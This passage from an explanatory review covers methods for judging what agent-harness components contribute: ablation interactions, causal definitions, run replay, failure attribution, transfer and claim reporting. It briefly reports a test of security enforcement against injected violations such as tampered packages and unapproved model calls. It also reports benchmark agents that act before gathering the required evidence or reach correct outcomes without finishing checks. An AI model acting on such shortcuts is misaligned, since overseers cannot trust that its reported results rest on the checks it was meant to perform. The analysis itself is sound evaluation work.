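Removing either checker causes a loss of 0, although the total gain from the two is 1. Removing either the search tool or the reader causes a loss of 1, and the total gain from those two is also 1. Adding components to a bare system one at a time produces an error of the same size in the opposite direction. Each checker would seem to account for the whole gain, while the search tool and the reader would each seem useless.

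### A ledger that needed lessons

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a travel-planning agent that runs on the model Qwen3.5-9B. Its harness has a ledger that tracks the job's state, a checkpoint partway through, an exit gate the agent must pass before submitting, and four hard blocks on certain actions. Another language model proposed changes to this harness over five rounds. The three accepted changes all went into a file of lessons on topics such as plan format and hotel location.

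They then removed parts of the finished harness and ran each version four times, on 48 development tasks and on 72 held-out tasks that were not used to choose the changes. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Version | Development tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 0.366 | 0.438 |
| Ledger without lessons | 0.317 | 0.362 |
| Lessons without ledger | 0.278 | 0.292 |
| Bare model | 0.290 | 0.346 |

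Tian and colleagues treat differences below 0.035 as noise. By that standard, the ledger without the lessons was no better than the bare model, but the full harness was better by 0.076 on the development tasks and 0.092 on the held-out tasks. The formula gives an interaction of 0.061 on the development tasks and 0.130 on the held-out ones. Each interaction has a standard error of about 0.023, based on the typical variation between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain them, especially the one on the held-out tasks.

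Comparing these four versions doesn't isolate the effects of the ledger and the lessons, because removing the ledger also removed the gate and the checkpoint, which depend on it, and the bare model also lacked the hard blocks. The version with the lessons but no ledger scored 0.054 below the bare model on the held-out tasks. One likely reason is that the rest of the harness was still built to use a ledger. In this version, 61 of 95 final plans cited ledger entries that didn't exist. A harness designed without a ledger would presumably not lead the agent to cite one, so part of the loss may come from the inconsistent harness and not from the missing ledger.

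Removing the gate, the checkpoint or the hard blocks separately made no clear difference. Tian and colleagues conclude that these rule-enforcing parts contribute little, except for the gate in a smaller model, where removing it lowered the score on the held-out tasks by 0.077. But nobody tested the 9B model with all three removed and the ledger and lessons kept, so when one part was removed, the others may have made up for it, as with the two checkers.

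Removing a component can also make no difference because the component never ran. In the smaller model's harness, one accepted change switched on a self-check whose prompt file didn't exist. Three changes to a web-browsing harness also never ran, but the automatic judge accepted them because they did no harm. Tian and colleagues now require evidence that a change's code ran at least once before they judge its effect.

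### Losses larger than the gain

In *Harness²* (2026), Xu, Chen and colleagues describe a system in which a language model rewrites an agent's harness for each new task. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rewriting raised the average score on WorkBuddy-Bench, a set of coding, web and office tasks, from 72.4 to 80.8. They then removed one group of components at a time from the improved harness, without letting the system rewrite anything to compensate.

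| Tasks | Total gain | Loss without prompt text | Loss without skills | Loss without scripts | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| Web | 8.4 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| Office | 9.4 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 13.2 |
| Average | 8.4 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 10.5 |

If we read the average losses as shares of the credit, the prompt text gets 18%, the skills 63% and the scripts 44%, for a total of 125%. This can happen when components depend on each other. In this harness, a skill can call a script. If the script adds 3 points but runs only when the agent opens the skill, removing either one loses those 3 points, so the sum counts them twice.

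The excess of 2.1 points could also be due to chance. Xu and colleagues report no margins of error for the removals. If each average has a standard error of 0.8 points, which is typical of their main results, the excess has a standard error of about 2.3 points. They rightly say that the results don't establish that the effects add up.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is the best-known way to make the shares add up to 100%. It averages what each component contributes when it is added, over every possible order of adding the components. It gives each of the two checkers half the credit, and it splits the credit between the search tool and the reader in the same way, although a team could safely remove one of the checkers but neither of the other two. Anyone deciding what to remove needs the outcomes of the four versions.

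### Checks that still block after a removal

*WebAgents* (2026), by Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues, shows the opposite pattern. WebAgents is software that runs agents published by other people while the user keeps control of the models, tools and budgets. The researchers injected 716 violations of its rules, such as a tampered package or a call to an unapproved model. The full system blocked all 716 and accepted all 295 harmless control cases. They then disabled eight enforcement components, one at a time.

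Without package verification, for example, the system still blocked 93 of the 191 violations involving packages. The published percentages imply that 469 violations got through across the eight tests. The system therefore blocked at least 247 of the 716 violations whichever single component was missing. The losses from removing one component at a time add up to at most 66% of the protection here, whereas in the rewritten harness they added up to 125% of the gain.

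The researchers left some checks in place when they disabled a component. With output validation disabled, for instance, the system still rejected text that it couldn't parse. The results therefore don't establish that the system has a backup for each of the 247. Fenoglio and colleagues warn that blocks that persist after a removal don't show that the system would be protected without any checks of that type.

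A system can also keep blocking some violations after one component is disabled because its components do different jobs, not because they are redundant. The system let through 18 of the 34 violations involving the user's consent without the authorization component, and 16 without the component that rechecks the plan just before a run. Since 18 and 16 add up to 34, these are probably different violations, each of which only one component could stop. Disabling both components would probably let all 34 through.

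### Removing a part before the system is built

All these experiments removed parts from a finished system. A developer may instead want to know how good the system could have become without a given part. *Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) reports an experiment on this question. The paper's harness, Beaver, extracts structured data from the text, tables and figures of medical papers. An automated search improves it over 34 iterations by finding the weakest stage of the work, trying changes and keeping those that raise the score.

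They left out one part at a time and gave each reduced version its own 34 iterations.

| Version | Score after its own search | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full Beaver | 81.0 | |
| No provenance traces (links from each value to its source) | 70.7 | 10.3 |
| No tools for reading tables and figures | 66.1 | 14.9 |
| No division of the work into stages | 60.5 | 20.5 |

The provenance traces don't count toward the score. Zhang and Liu think they help mainly by making errors easier to find during the search, which improves later changes. If so, removing the traces from the finished harness might barely lower the score, although developing it without them lowered the score by 10.3 points. Both results would be correct, because the finished harness could run without the traces even though the search had depended on them.

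Optimizing again after removing a part can also make the loss smaller, because the search may find a substitute. A team that wants to shorten a working harness should therefore remove parts from the finished version, while a team deciding what to build next learns more from repeating the development without the part.

The three losses sum to 45.7 points, although Beaver's gain over its base agent was 23.6. The parts appear to depend heavily on each other, since the stages also guide where the search looks for failures. The exact sizes warrant caution, partly because the 8 papers that guided the search were among the 23 used for the final scores. In addition, Zhang and Liu ran each harness three times but appear to have carried out only one search per version, so the margins of error don't include variation between searches.

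### What caused this particular result?

Ablations give averages over many runs. After an incident, people want to know why one run ended as it did, and they can't determine that from the average alone.

In the earlier example, an agent fixes a bug in 7 of 10 runs with a reviewer and 5 of 10 without one. Suppose we want to know whether a particular one of the 7 successful runs needed the reviewer, and that we could see how each of the 10 runs would have gone without it. Five of them would have succeeded. If those five are all among the 7 successes, then 2 of the 7 needed the reviewer. If the reviewer also caused some runs to fail, more of the successes needed it, up to 5 of the 7. The average effect of 20 percentage points is therefore consistent with a 29% to 71% chance that this success depended on the reviewer.

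The question in this example is a but-for test, which courts also use. Under this test, an event caused a result if the result would not have happened without the event. The test works well when there are no backups, but it fails with the two checkers. Suppose both flag the empty password in the same run and the agent fixes it. Either warning would have been enough without the other, so by the but-for test neither caused the fix, even though nothing else caused it.

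Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, proposed a definition in 2005 that handles backups. In simplified form, an event caused a result if

1. both happened,
2. there is a permitted way of fixing some of the other facts under which the result would not have happened without the event, and
3. no smaller part of the event meets these conditions.

The 2005 version lets us, within limits, hold the other facts at values they didn't have. If we suppose that B stayed silent, the fix depends on A's warning, so A's warning was a cause. By the same argument, so was B's. Halpern's 2015 revision lets us hold other facts only at the values they actually had. Since B did give a warning, A's warning alone no longer counts as a cause. Together, the two warnings are a cause, and each is part of it.

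The result is different if the checkers run in turn. A flags the error, the agent fixes it, and B then finds nothing wrong. Without A, B would have caught the error, so there is again no cause under the but-for test. But if we take away A's warning and hold fixed the fact that B raised no objection, the error gets through. A's warning was therefore the cause of the fix under both versions of the definition, and B did not contribute.

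Ablations would give identical results whether the checkers run together or in turn. A trace would distinguish the two cases, because it shows which checker flagged the error and what the other one received as input. Traces supply the facts that the definition holds fixed, but they can't replace the counterfactual question.

The definition can give different answers depending on which facts the investigator treats as separate. Its basic form also assumes that the same circumstances always lead to the same result, which is often untrue of a language model.

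### Replaying a run from a changed step

An investigator can test a suspected cause by replaying the run:

1. Restore the files and the model's input to their state just before the suspected step.
2. Change only that step, for example by deleting the reviewer's comment.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and grade the outcome.
4. Repeat this many times, and also replay the run many times with the step unchanged.

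Suppose an agent read an outdated file at step 12 and later failed. It fails in 14 of 20 replays with the outdated file and in 4 of 20 with the current file. Reading the outdated file raised the chance of failure from roughly 20% to 70%, given everything the agent had done up to that point.

The unchanged replays matter because the agent succeeded in 6 of the 20 even with the outdated file. An investigator who corrected the file, replayed the run once and saw the agent succeed would have only weak evidence that the file caused the original failure.

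Replay also misses some causes if the investigator changes only one step at a time. If a run contains two mistakes and either alone is enough to make it fail, correcting just one won't make the run succeed, so the investigator has to correct both together.

The environment of a run may be impossible to restore, because a website may have changed, a vendor may have updated the model, or the agent may have sent an email that nobody can take back. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) lists randomness and changing environments among the open problems for replay. It also describes a project in which agents translated more than a million lines of COBOL, an old business programming language, into Java. If the new program behaves differently from the old one, the agent may have overlooked the relevant code, misread it, or understood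 it and made an error in the Java version. The trace can suggest each explanation without showing which is correct, and each calls for a different repair.

### Asking a model to find the mistake

Replaying runs takes a lot of compute, so researchers have built methods for identifying the step responsible for a failure from the record of the run. Most of this work concerns systems in which several agents cooperate. *DCFA* (2026) describes the target as the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. This is close to a but-for test and has the same weakness, because if two mistakes were each enough to cause the failure, correcting only one changes nothing and no single step fits the description. If the agent sometimes succeeds anyway, "could reverse" is also very easy to satisfy.

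*DCFA*'s description also implies that each failure has one decisive step, as do the usual measures of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes step accuracy, the share of runs in which a method picks the labeled step, from agent accuracy, the share in which it picks a step by the right agent. High agent accuracy is easier to achieve because one agent may take many steps.

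*BLADE* (2026) reports the following averages over five sets of failed runs:

| Method | Step accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 57.6% | 66.8% |
| Best earlier method on each measure | 52.0% | 64.0% |

BLADE therefore identifies the wrong step in about 42% of failures. All-at-once, the best earlier method for finding the step, has a language model read the whole record in one go. BLADE beat it by 2.2 to 11.1 points.

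*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that step accuracy was markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method it tested on the Who&When benchmark. Two methods that rely on a fixed assumption about how errors spread were also worse at naming the agent on some longer runs. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a filter that picks out unusual parts of the run before a language model reads it. The filter improved agent accuracy by 11.2% and step accuracy by 7.7% across six methods.

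*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a more lenient measure, the share of answers that fall within a fixed number of steps of the labeled one. This measure is reasonable if a person will read that part of the trace anyway, but it is not enough to support a claim about cause, because a nearby step may have been harmless.

These methods are useful for deciding where to look first. But their scores measure agreement with a label, and in naturally occurring failures that label depends on someone's judgment about what would have happened otherwise. Replaying the named step would test that judgment.

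### Four levels of evidence about a bad result

Liu and Chen (2026), in *OOM-RL II*, study a stock-trading system whose code was written largely by language-model agents under human direction. The system did badly in the spring of 2026 and then recovered strongly, but nobody could replay what had happened. The code and settings had changed during those months, and the records didn't show which version had produced each recommendation. People had also replaced some recommended stocks by hand. Liu and Chen therefore couldn't show what had caused the losses. They couldn't even show that one unchanged model had been in use throughout the bad period, as the natural explanation assumed, which was that market conditions had turned against a fixed model and then improved.

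They separate four levels of claim. The examples below apply the levels to an invented coding agent.

| Level | Example | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observed outcome | The agent failed 70 of 200 tasks | A direct record of the results |
| Symptom relative to a reference | It failed 10 more than last month's version did | A stated comparison, period and set of tasks |
| Attribution to a subsystem | The extra failures occur in runs where the reviewer timed out | Records of which version ran and what it did, and a comparison that separates the likely explanations |
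| Causal root cause | The timeouts caused the extra failures | An experiment, a natural experiment, or a justified argument about what would otherwise have happened |

The division is useful because incident reports often skip from the second level to the fourth. Meeting the listed needs doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, and an investigator doesn't have to work through the levels in order. The scheme comes from a single trading system, and Liu and Chen have not yet tested the record-keeping they propose alongside it.

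In one incident, a plausible diagnosis was wrong at the third level. A language model that reviewed the trading system suggested changing a setting for the end date of the training period. In the mode then in use, the code calculated that date from other settings, so the change would not have affected it. The operators did not make the change.

Even perfect records are not enough to establish the fourth level. In March 2026, a code change altered how the system looked up its stored predictions. Liu and Chen imagine a recommendation that led to a loss, with no record of whether the old or the new lookup had produced it. Finding that record later would show which lookup ran, but not whether the other one would have avoided the loss, because that also depends on what the people and the market would have done next.

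## Which conclusions carry over from one kind of evidence to another

Evidence for one claim about a component is sometimes enough to establish another. If a trace shows that a reviewing step ran yesterday, the step must have existed then. But people more often infer that a component ran because it exists, or that it changed the outcome because it ran, and those inferences usually need more evidence.

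*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) provides several real counterexamples from a study of 147 incidents on a platform where agents write, test and repair software. The team that built the platform also diagnosed the incidents, but in most cases it confirmed the cause by undoing the fix and reproducing the failure. The individual cases are therefore fairly credible, but they don't show how common such failures are, because the record is biased toward incidents that somebody thought worth writing down.

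| Inference | Verdict | Proof, counterexample or condition |
|---|---|---|
| It ran, so it existed | Valid | Code that executed was present in that version at that time |
| It is present, so it ran | Invalid | An agent may never open an installed skill file |
| It ran, so it helped | Invalid | A file restriction on Shaikh and colleagues' platform ran and blocked a correct repair |
| No path in the code leads from it to the outcome, so it has no effect | Valid under conditions | If nothing that determines the outcome depends on it, altering it changes nothing. The source must be complete and current, and the search must cover shared files, settings and budgets |
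| Nobody has seen it run, so it cannot run | Invalid | A component with a 4% call rate goes uncalled in 60 runs about 9% of the time |
| It did not run, so it had no effect | Valid under conditions | Its presence must not matter in itself. A skill's description can influence a model that never opens the skill |
| It has no average effect, so it did not run | Invalid | A reviewer that rescues eight tasks and spoils eight has run many times |
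| Removing it lowers success, so it works as described | Invalid | A reviewer that always replies "check the edge cases again" can raise success without reading the patch |
| It is absent from the code, so the agent lacks the ability | Valid under conditions | The model must be unable to do the work itself. A model without a planner can still write a plan |
| The outcome was right, so the check ran | Invalid | An agent can correctly refuse a refund without looking at the account |
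| It helps on average, so it caused this success | Invalid | If success rises from 50% to 70%, as few as two in seven successes may have needed it |
| It helped there, so it will help here | Valid under conditions | Nothing that changes the effect may differ between the settings, unless a correction accounts for it |

A component can be present and switched on but still unable to act. Shaikh and colleagues' platform had a rule that granted extra attempts to an agent whose repair was making progress. The rule measured progress by counting the problems reported in failed attempts. For one class of failures, the platform recorded only the name of the failing check, which stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none. The count was always one, so the rule could never grant an extra attempt for these failures. Another rule for stopping stalled repairs compared the same names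 and stopped every such repair in its third round. One run had finished all six parts of a program but ended with three.

This explanation supports the claim that the rule could not act on those failures, which a lack of past activity alone would not establish. The same team once suspected that a retry mechanism was missing, then found that it existed and had executed twice in the run they were examining.

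If nobody has seen a component run, the most direct test is to create the conditions that should make it run. The team tests its guards, which are checks for particular faults, by putting each fault back and seeing whether the guard catches it. It deleted two guards after it found no such change that triggered them. This is sensible, but it shows only that the changes the team tried didn't trigger the guards, unless someone also proves from the code that no such change could.

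A component can also run exactly as written and prevent success. One rule on the platform limited a repairing agent to the files named in a diagnosis. The diagnosis was wrong, so the agent couldn't even read the file that contained the defect, and it took 107 turns without an accepted edit. A trace of that run would show the rule working correctly. By contrast, Jarmak points out that a review can record a rejection without stopping anything if the harness doesn't make the next step depend on the verdict.

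A right outcome is weak evidence that a check took place. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Evidence to Action* with SafeActBench, a benchmark in which agents look up records and decide whether to take actions such as refunding a charge. In 175 of its 656 cases, the agent should investigate and then take no action. Across ten combinations of model and harness, agents correctly took no action but didn't finish the investigation in 22% to 63% of runs on those cases. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), who study agents that act on speech, write in *Voice Agents* that even observing the new state of the world doesn't confirm that the user's goal was met.

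If a component is missing from an agent's code, that is good evidence that the agent lacks the access the component would provide, but poor evidence that the model can't do the component's work itself. A model without a memory store may still keep notes in an ordinary project file, but it can't give itself permission to run programs. The agents on Shaikh and colleagues' platform have seven tools, none of them a command line. They can start a program only by requesting a declared check or by writing a file, which triggers certain programs automatically. To find out whether a model does a missing component's work, someone has to read traces or test the ability directly.

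### Failure of implementation and failure of theory

People who evaluate social programs have long had to explain why a promising program shows no benefit. In a 1997 chapter in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, reprinted with a comment by Rogers (2007), Carol Weiss discussed two explanations. Implementation failure means the program didn't carry out the intended activities. Theory failure means the activities took place but didn't produce the desired effects. Weiss credits the distinction to Edward Suchman's 1967 book *Evaluative Research*.

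If an agent never requests a review, the reviewing step has an implementation failure. If reviews take place but the patches get no better, the theory that reviews improve patches has failed, and getting the agent to request more won't help.

A reviewer whose comments the agent ignores is harder to classify. By the 1967 definition this is a theory failure, because the reviews took place. But Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland (1976), in *Evaluation Research*, reproduce a later diagram by Suchman with three stages: an activity, a causal process and a desired effect. Program failure is a break between the activity and the causal process, and theory failure is a break between the process and the effect. Ignored comments would count as program failure under this scheme, because they never led the agent to reconsider its patch. Chatterjee and colleagues object that when a program fails to influence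 the process, its theory is also in question. The objection is reasonable, because the theory behind a reviewer includes the assumption that the agent will act on comments. Identifying the step that failed is therefore more useful than arguing over the label.

Weiss, in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, recommends tracking a program in such small steps. She breaks a job-training program for young people into 15 of them, from training being available nearby to graduates staying in their jobs. As a rough illustration, if each step worked for 90% of the people who reached it, only

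0.9^15 ≈ 21%

would get through them all. A long chain can have a small effect even if no single step fails badly.

In one of Chatterjee and colleagues' cases, an implementation failure could be mistaken for evidence against a theory. A Florida county set up a program to coordinate services for patients leaving state mental hospitals. There, 46.9% of patients returned to the hospital, compared with 38.5% in a similar county without the program. But only 71.9% of the program's patients received services from local agencies, compared with 91.7% in the other county. Only 36.3% had their first contact within a month, compared with 81.3%. The program hadn't delivered the prompt, coordinated care it was meant to provide, so the readmissions couldn't show whether such care works. Chatterjee and colleagues recognize this, but they also read the results as support for theories that call for changes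 in social structure. The results don't support those theories either, because the study didn't test such changes.

A program can also succeed for reasons its designers didn't have in mind, as *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* describes. Weiss distinguishes implementation theory, which specifies how to carry out the program, from programmatic theory, which specifies the mechanisms by which it produces results. Someone deciding whether to keep a successful program unchanged can ignore the mechanism, but shortening the program or using it elsewhere requires knowing what produces the benefit. Rogers complains that many evaluations check only whether each planned stage happened. An assessment of an agent that relies on traces alone has the same limitation.

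### Reading a null result

If an experiment finds no difference between having a component and not having it, there are at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that separates it from the others |
|---|---|
| The component never ran | Traces, including the stored input that shows whether the harness offered it |
| It ran without influence | The path of its output through the code, or a test that alters its content and compares the agent's next actions |
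| It helped some tasks and harmed others | Repeated runs of each task, to see whether grades change more than they do between identical runs |
| Another component did the same job | An experiment that removes both |
| The test was too small | The confidence interval, followed by more runs or more tasks |

A grade can also be too coarse to register an effect, for example if the agent solves every task with or without the component.

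The confidence interval is the best place to start, because it shows whether there is a null result to explain. Suppose the interval runs from −1 to +1 point, and the team wouldn't care about an effect smaller than 3 points. The component then has no worthwhile average effect on those tasks, and traces and further experiments can help show why. If the interval runs from −12 to +12 points, the component may have a large effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

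*From Evidence to Action* reports an estimated difference of exactly zero between two harnesses. Lin and colleagues took cases that called for one action and made a decisive record unavailable. For the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this reduced the share of runs with an action by 45.2 percentage points, both in DeepSeek's own harness and in the harness built with the Inspect software that they used with every model. But the comparison covered only 42 cases, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −11.9 to +11.9 points, or five cases either way. Lin and colleagues rightly say that this doesn't establish that the harnesses are equivalent. The estimate also covers only how much the missing record reduced action, not overall success. With the record missing, the two harnesses led to different decisions in 6 of 43 cases.

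As in the equivalence tests described earlier, the whole interval would have to lie within a margin chosen in advance. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so an interval of 5 points either way would have required about

42 × (11.9 / 5)² ≈ 240 cases.

Small differences in success can also hide large differences in behavior, so success rates alone can't show that the choice of harness hardly matters. On SafeActBench tasks that require a single action, GLM-5.2 failed in 68% of runs with the ZCode harness and 69% with Inspect. With ZCode, it acted before gathering the required evidence in 66% of runs and failed to act in 1%. With Inspect, those rates were 29% and 37%.

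Gains and losses on different cases can also cancel out. Lin and colleagues counted a case as solved if at least two of three runs succeeded. By that measure, Qwen3.8-Flash solved 75 cases only in the Qwen Code harness and 59 only in Inspect. The net difference is 16 of 570 cases, or 2.8 percentage points, and its interval includes zero. But the results differed between harnesses on 134 cases, or 23.5%.

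Chance probably explains only a small part of that disagreement. Across all the combinations, the standard deviation of the success rate between repetitions was at most 0.7 points. If the cases vary independently, the average variance of a single case is at most about

570 × 0.007² ≈ 0.028.

Two identical runs would disagree on about 6% of cases. The choice of harness therefore seems to matter for many individual cases, although it makes little difference on average.

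### Carrying a result to another setting

An experiment measures an effect for the tasks, model and harness version it used. Jarmak calls transfer between small software projects and very large ones "an assumption to test rather than a default". Lin and colleagues' results support similar caution about transfer between models. Compared with Inspect, the harness associated with each model's family raised DeepSeek's success by 4.4 points (95% interval 1.1 to 7.9) but lowered GLM's by 6.8 (2.5 to 11.2). GLM's result refutes the general rule that a model does best in the harness associated with its family. The two family harnesses are different, so the results don't show that the same harness can help one model and hurt another.

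Changing the form of the task can matter more. On the same 100 cases, three combinations of model and harness were right 95% to 99% of the time when they received all the evidence and judged a proposed action. When they had to gather the evidence, construct the action and execute it, they succeeded in 28% to 52% of cases. All the proposed actions in the judging test were valid, so approving everything would have scored 100%. However, the models rejected all 24 invalid actions in a separate check.

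Lin and colleagues then ran a more balanced comparison, with equal numbers of actions to allow, block and postpone. This time the agents received the proposed action in both conditions, and the only difference was whether they had to gather the evidence themselves. Agents given the evidence scored 5 to 22 points higher in seven combinations and 10 points lower in an eighth. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from having to construct and execute the action, though the scenarios weren't all the same.

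Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, worked out when an experimental result can be "transported" to a setting where nobody has run the experiment. An investigator draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, then marks every variable that behaves differently in the new setting. In the simplest case, some measured characteristic, such as task difficulty, accounts for all the marked differences. Tasks of equal difficulty would then have the same average effect in both settings, and the investigator only has to reweight the groups:

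effect in the new setting = sum over groups of (effect in the group × the group's share of the new tasks).

In the invented example, the reviewing step added 1 success per 100 easy tasks and 7 per 100 hard ones, which gave an average of 4 points because the tasks were half easy and half hard. Suppose another team wants to use the reviewer on tasks that are 90% easy. If difficulty is the only relevant difference, the expected gain is

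0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6 points.

The other team can estimate this by counting its easy and hard tasks, without running the experiment. The estimate's accuracy depends on the difficulty labels and on the estimates for each group, which are less precise than the overall average.

Reweighting won't correct for a change of model. A new model may respond differently to comments and may catch more errors by itself, so the mark in the diagram is on the outcome. The old experiment then doesn't determine the effect, and the team needs results with the new model. A change of harness can cause the same problem, for example if the new one already has a checker that catches the same errors. Results carry over more easily to a new version of the same harness if a comparison of the code shows that neither the component nor anything connected to it has changed, and if the vendor hasn't changed the model.

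Bareinboim and Pearl showed that their rules yield a correction whenever the diagram permits one. The diagram is the weak point, because nobody can list with much confidence everything that determines how a language model responds to a review. So for agents, the method is better at showing which assumptions a transfer requires than at predicting exact effects. Results from many settings also give reason to expect transfer. Skills helped every combination of model and harness in *SkillsBench*, so they would probably help another one on similar tasks, though the size of the gain is harder to predict.

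### Code, records or experiments?

The strongest argument for reading the code is that the findings also apply to future runs. Traces could show that the rule for stalled repairs stopped ten repairs in the third round, but the code shows why it would stop every repair of that kind. Reading code also takes far fewer resources than running hundreds of tasks.

But readers make mistakes about what code does in practice. Traces can correct those mistakes, as they did for the supposedly missing retry mechanism.

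Measuring what a component adds still takes an experiment with comparable runs. Shaikh and colleagues describe one comparison as an ablation, but they acknowledge that the runs weren't randomly assigned. Their platform has a mode that omits several testing stages, and the first runs to reach a working preview in a browser used that mode. People had chosen it for parts of a program that were too large for the normal process, so the runs also differed in the work they had to do. The comparison exposed defects that the omitted stages had been hiding, but it can't show whether those stages help or hinder delivery.

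Their smaller tests are more convincing. When they restored the old version of the progress rule and replayed a repair that was making progress, the rule again stopped it in the third round. When they undid a different part of the fix, a repair that was stuck never stopped. These tests establish that the fix affects the decision to stop, but not that it affects how often the platform delivers working software.

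A good experiment should count for more than any amount of code reading when a team is deciding whether to keep a component. To show that something can never happen, a proof from the code should count for more than any number of traces. A team with little time should still read the code and any existing traces before running an experiment, because they may show that the experiment would be pointless. Reading them first also makes the result easier to interpret, especially a null one.

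### Stating a claim so that others can check it

*Agent Mesh* lists 12 mechanisms by status:

| Status | Number of mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Running, measured | 5 |
| Running | 2 |
| Running, success criteria unvalidated | 1 |
| Specified but not built | 2 |
| Designed but not built | 2 |

The status table is a good way to report existence, because readers can't mistake the four unbuilt mechanisms for working ones. The label "Running, measured" is easier to misread. One mechanism with this label includes a rule for relaxing file restrictions, and the evidence is that the rule acted five times, which shows only that it ran. Another is supposed to give a failing repair one more round with a stronger model, but this works for only four of eleven repair strategies. Someone who read only the table could miss two caveats that Shaikh and colleagues state elsewhere: they haven't measured how effective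 their mechanisms are, and changes observed after deployment aren't effect sizes because the platform was also changing in other ways.

Filling in a short form with five entries for each claim would prevent most of these misunderstandings. The example below is for the invented reviewing step and uses an invented version number.

| | Existence | Operation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The step is present and switched on | The agent calls it in about 50% of runs | It raises the success rate by about 4 points |
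| Version | Harness 2.3, with named releases of both models | The same | The same, compared with 2.3 with the step off |
| Setting | The team's saved settings | Those settings, on 200 bug-fixing tasks, half easy and half hard | The same tasks, run once with the step and once without |
| Evidence | Source code and settings | Traces with calls in 100 of 200 runs | 12 gains and 4 losses, p = 0.077, 95% interval roughly 0 to 8 points |
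| Scope | This version and these settings only | About 26% if 90% of tasks are easy and the calling rates hold | About 1.6 points if 90% of tasks are easy and the effects by difficulty hold |
| What would refute it | A start with these settings in which the agent has no reviewer | New runs on the same tasks with a rate clearly different from 50% | Six new runs of each version with an interval entirely below 4 points |

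The status table in *Agent Mesh* has an entry for evidence or remaining work, but none for version, scope or refutation. However, the paper also plans a controlled experiment that would introduce faults on purpose and measure how often agents repeat completed actions and how much work is lost. Shaikh and colleagues say that if neither problem is significant, the premise is weak and the work should stop.
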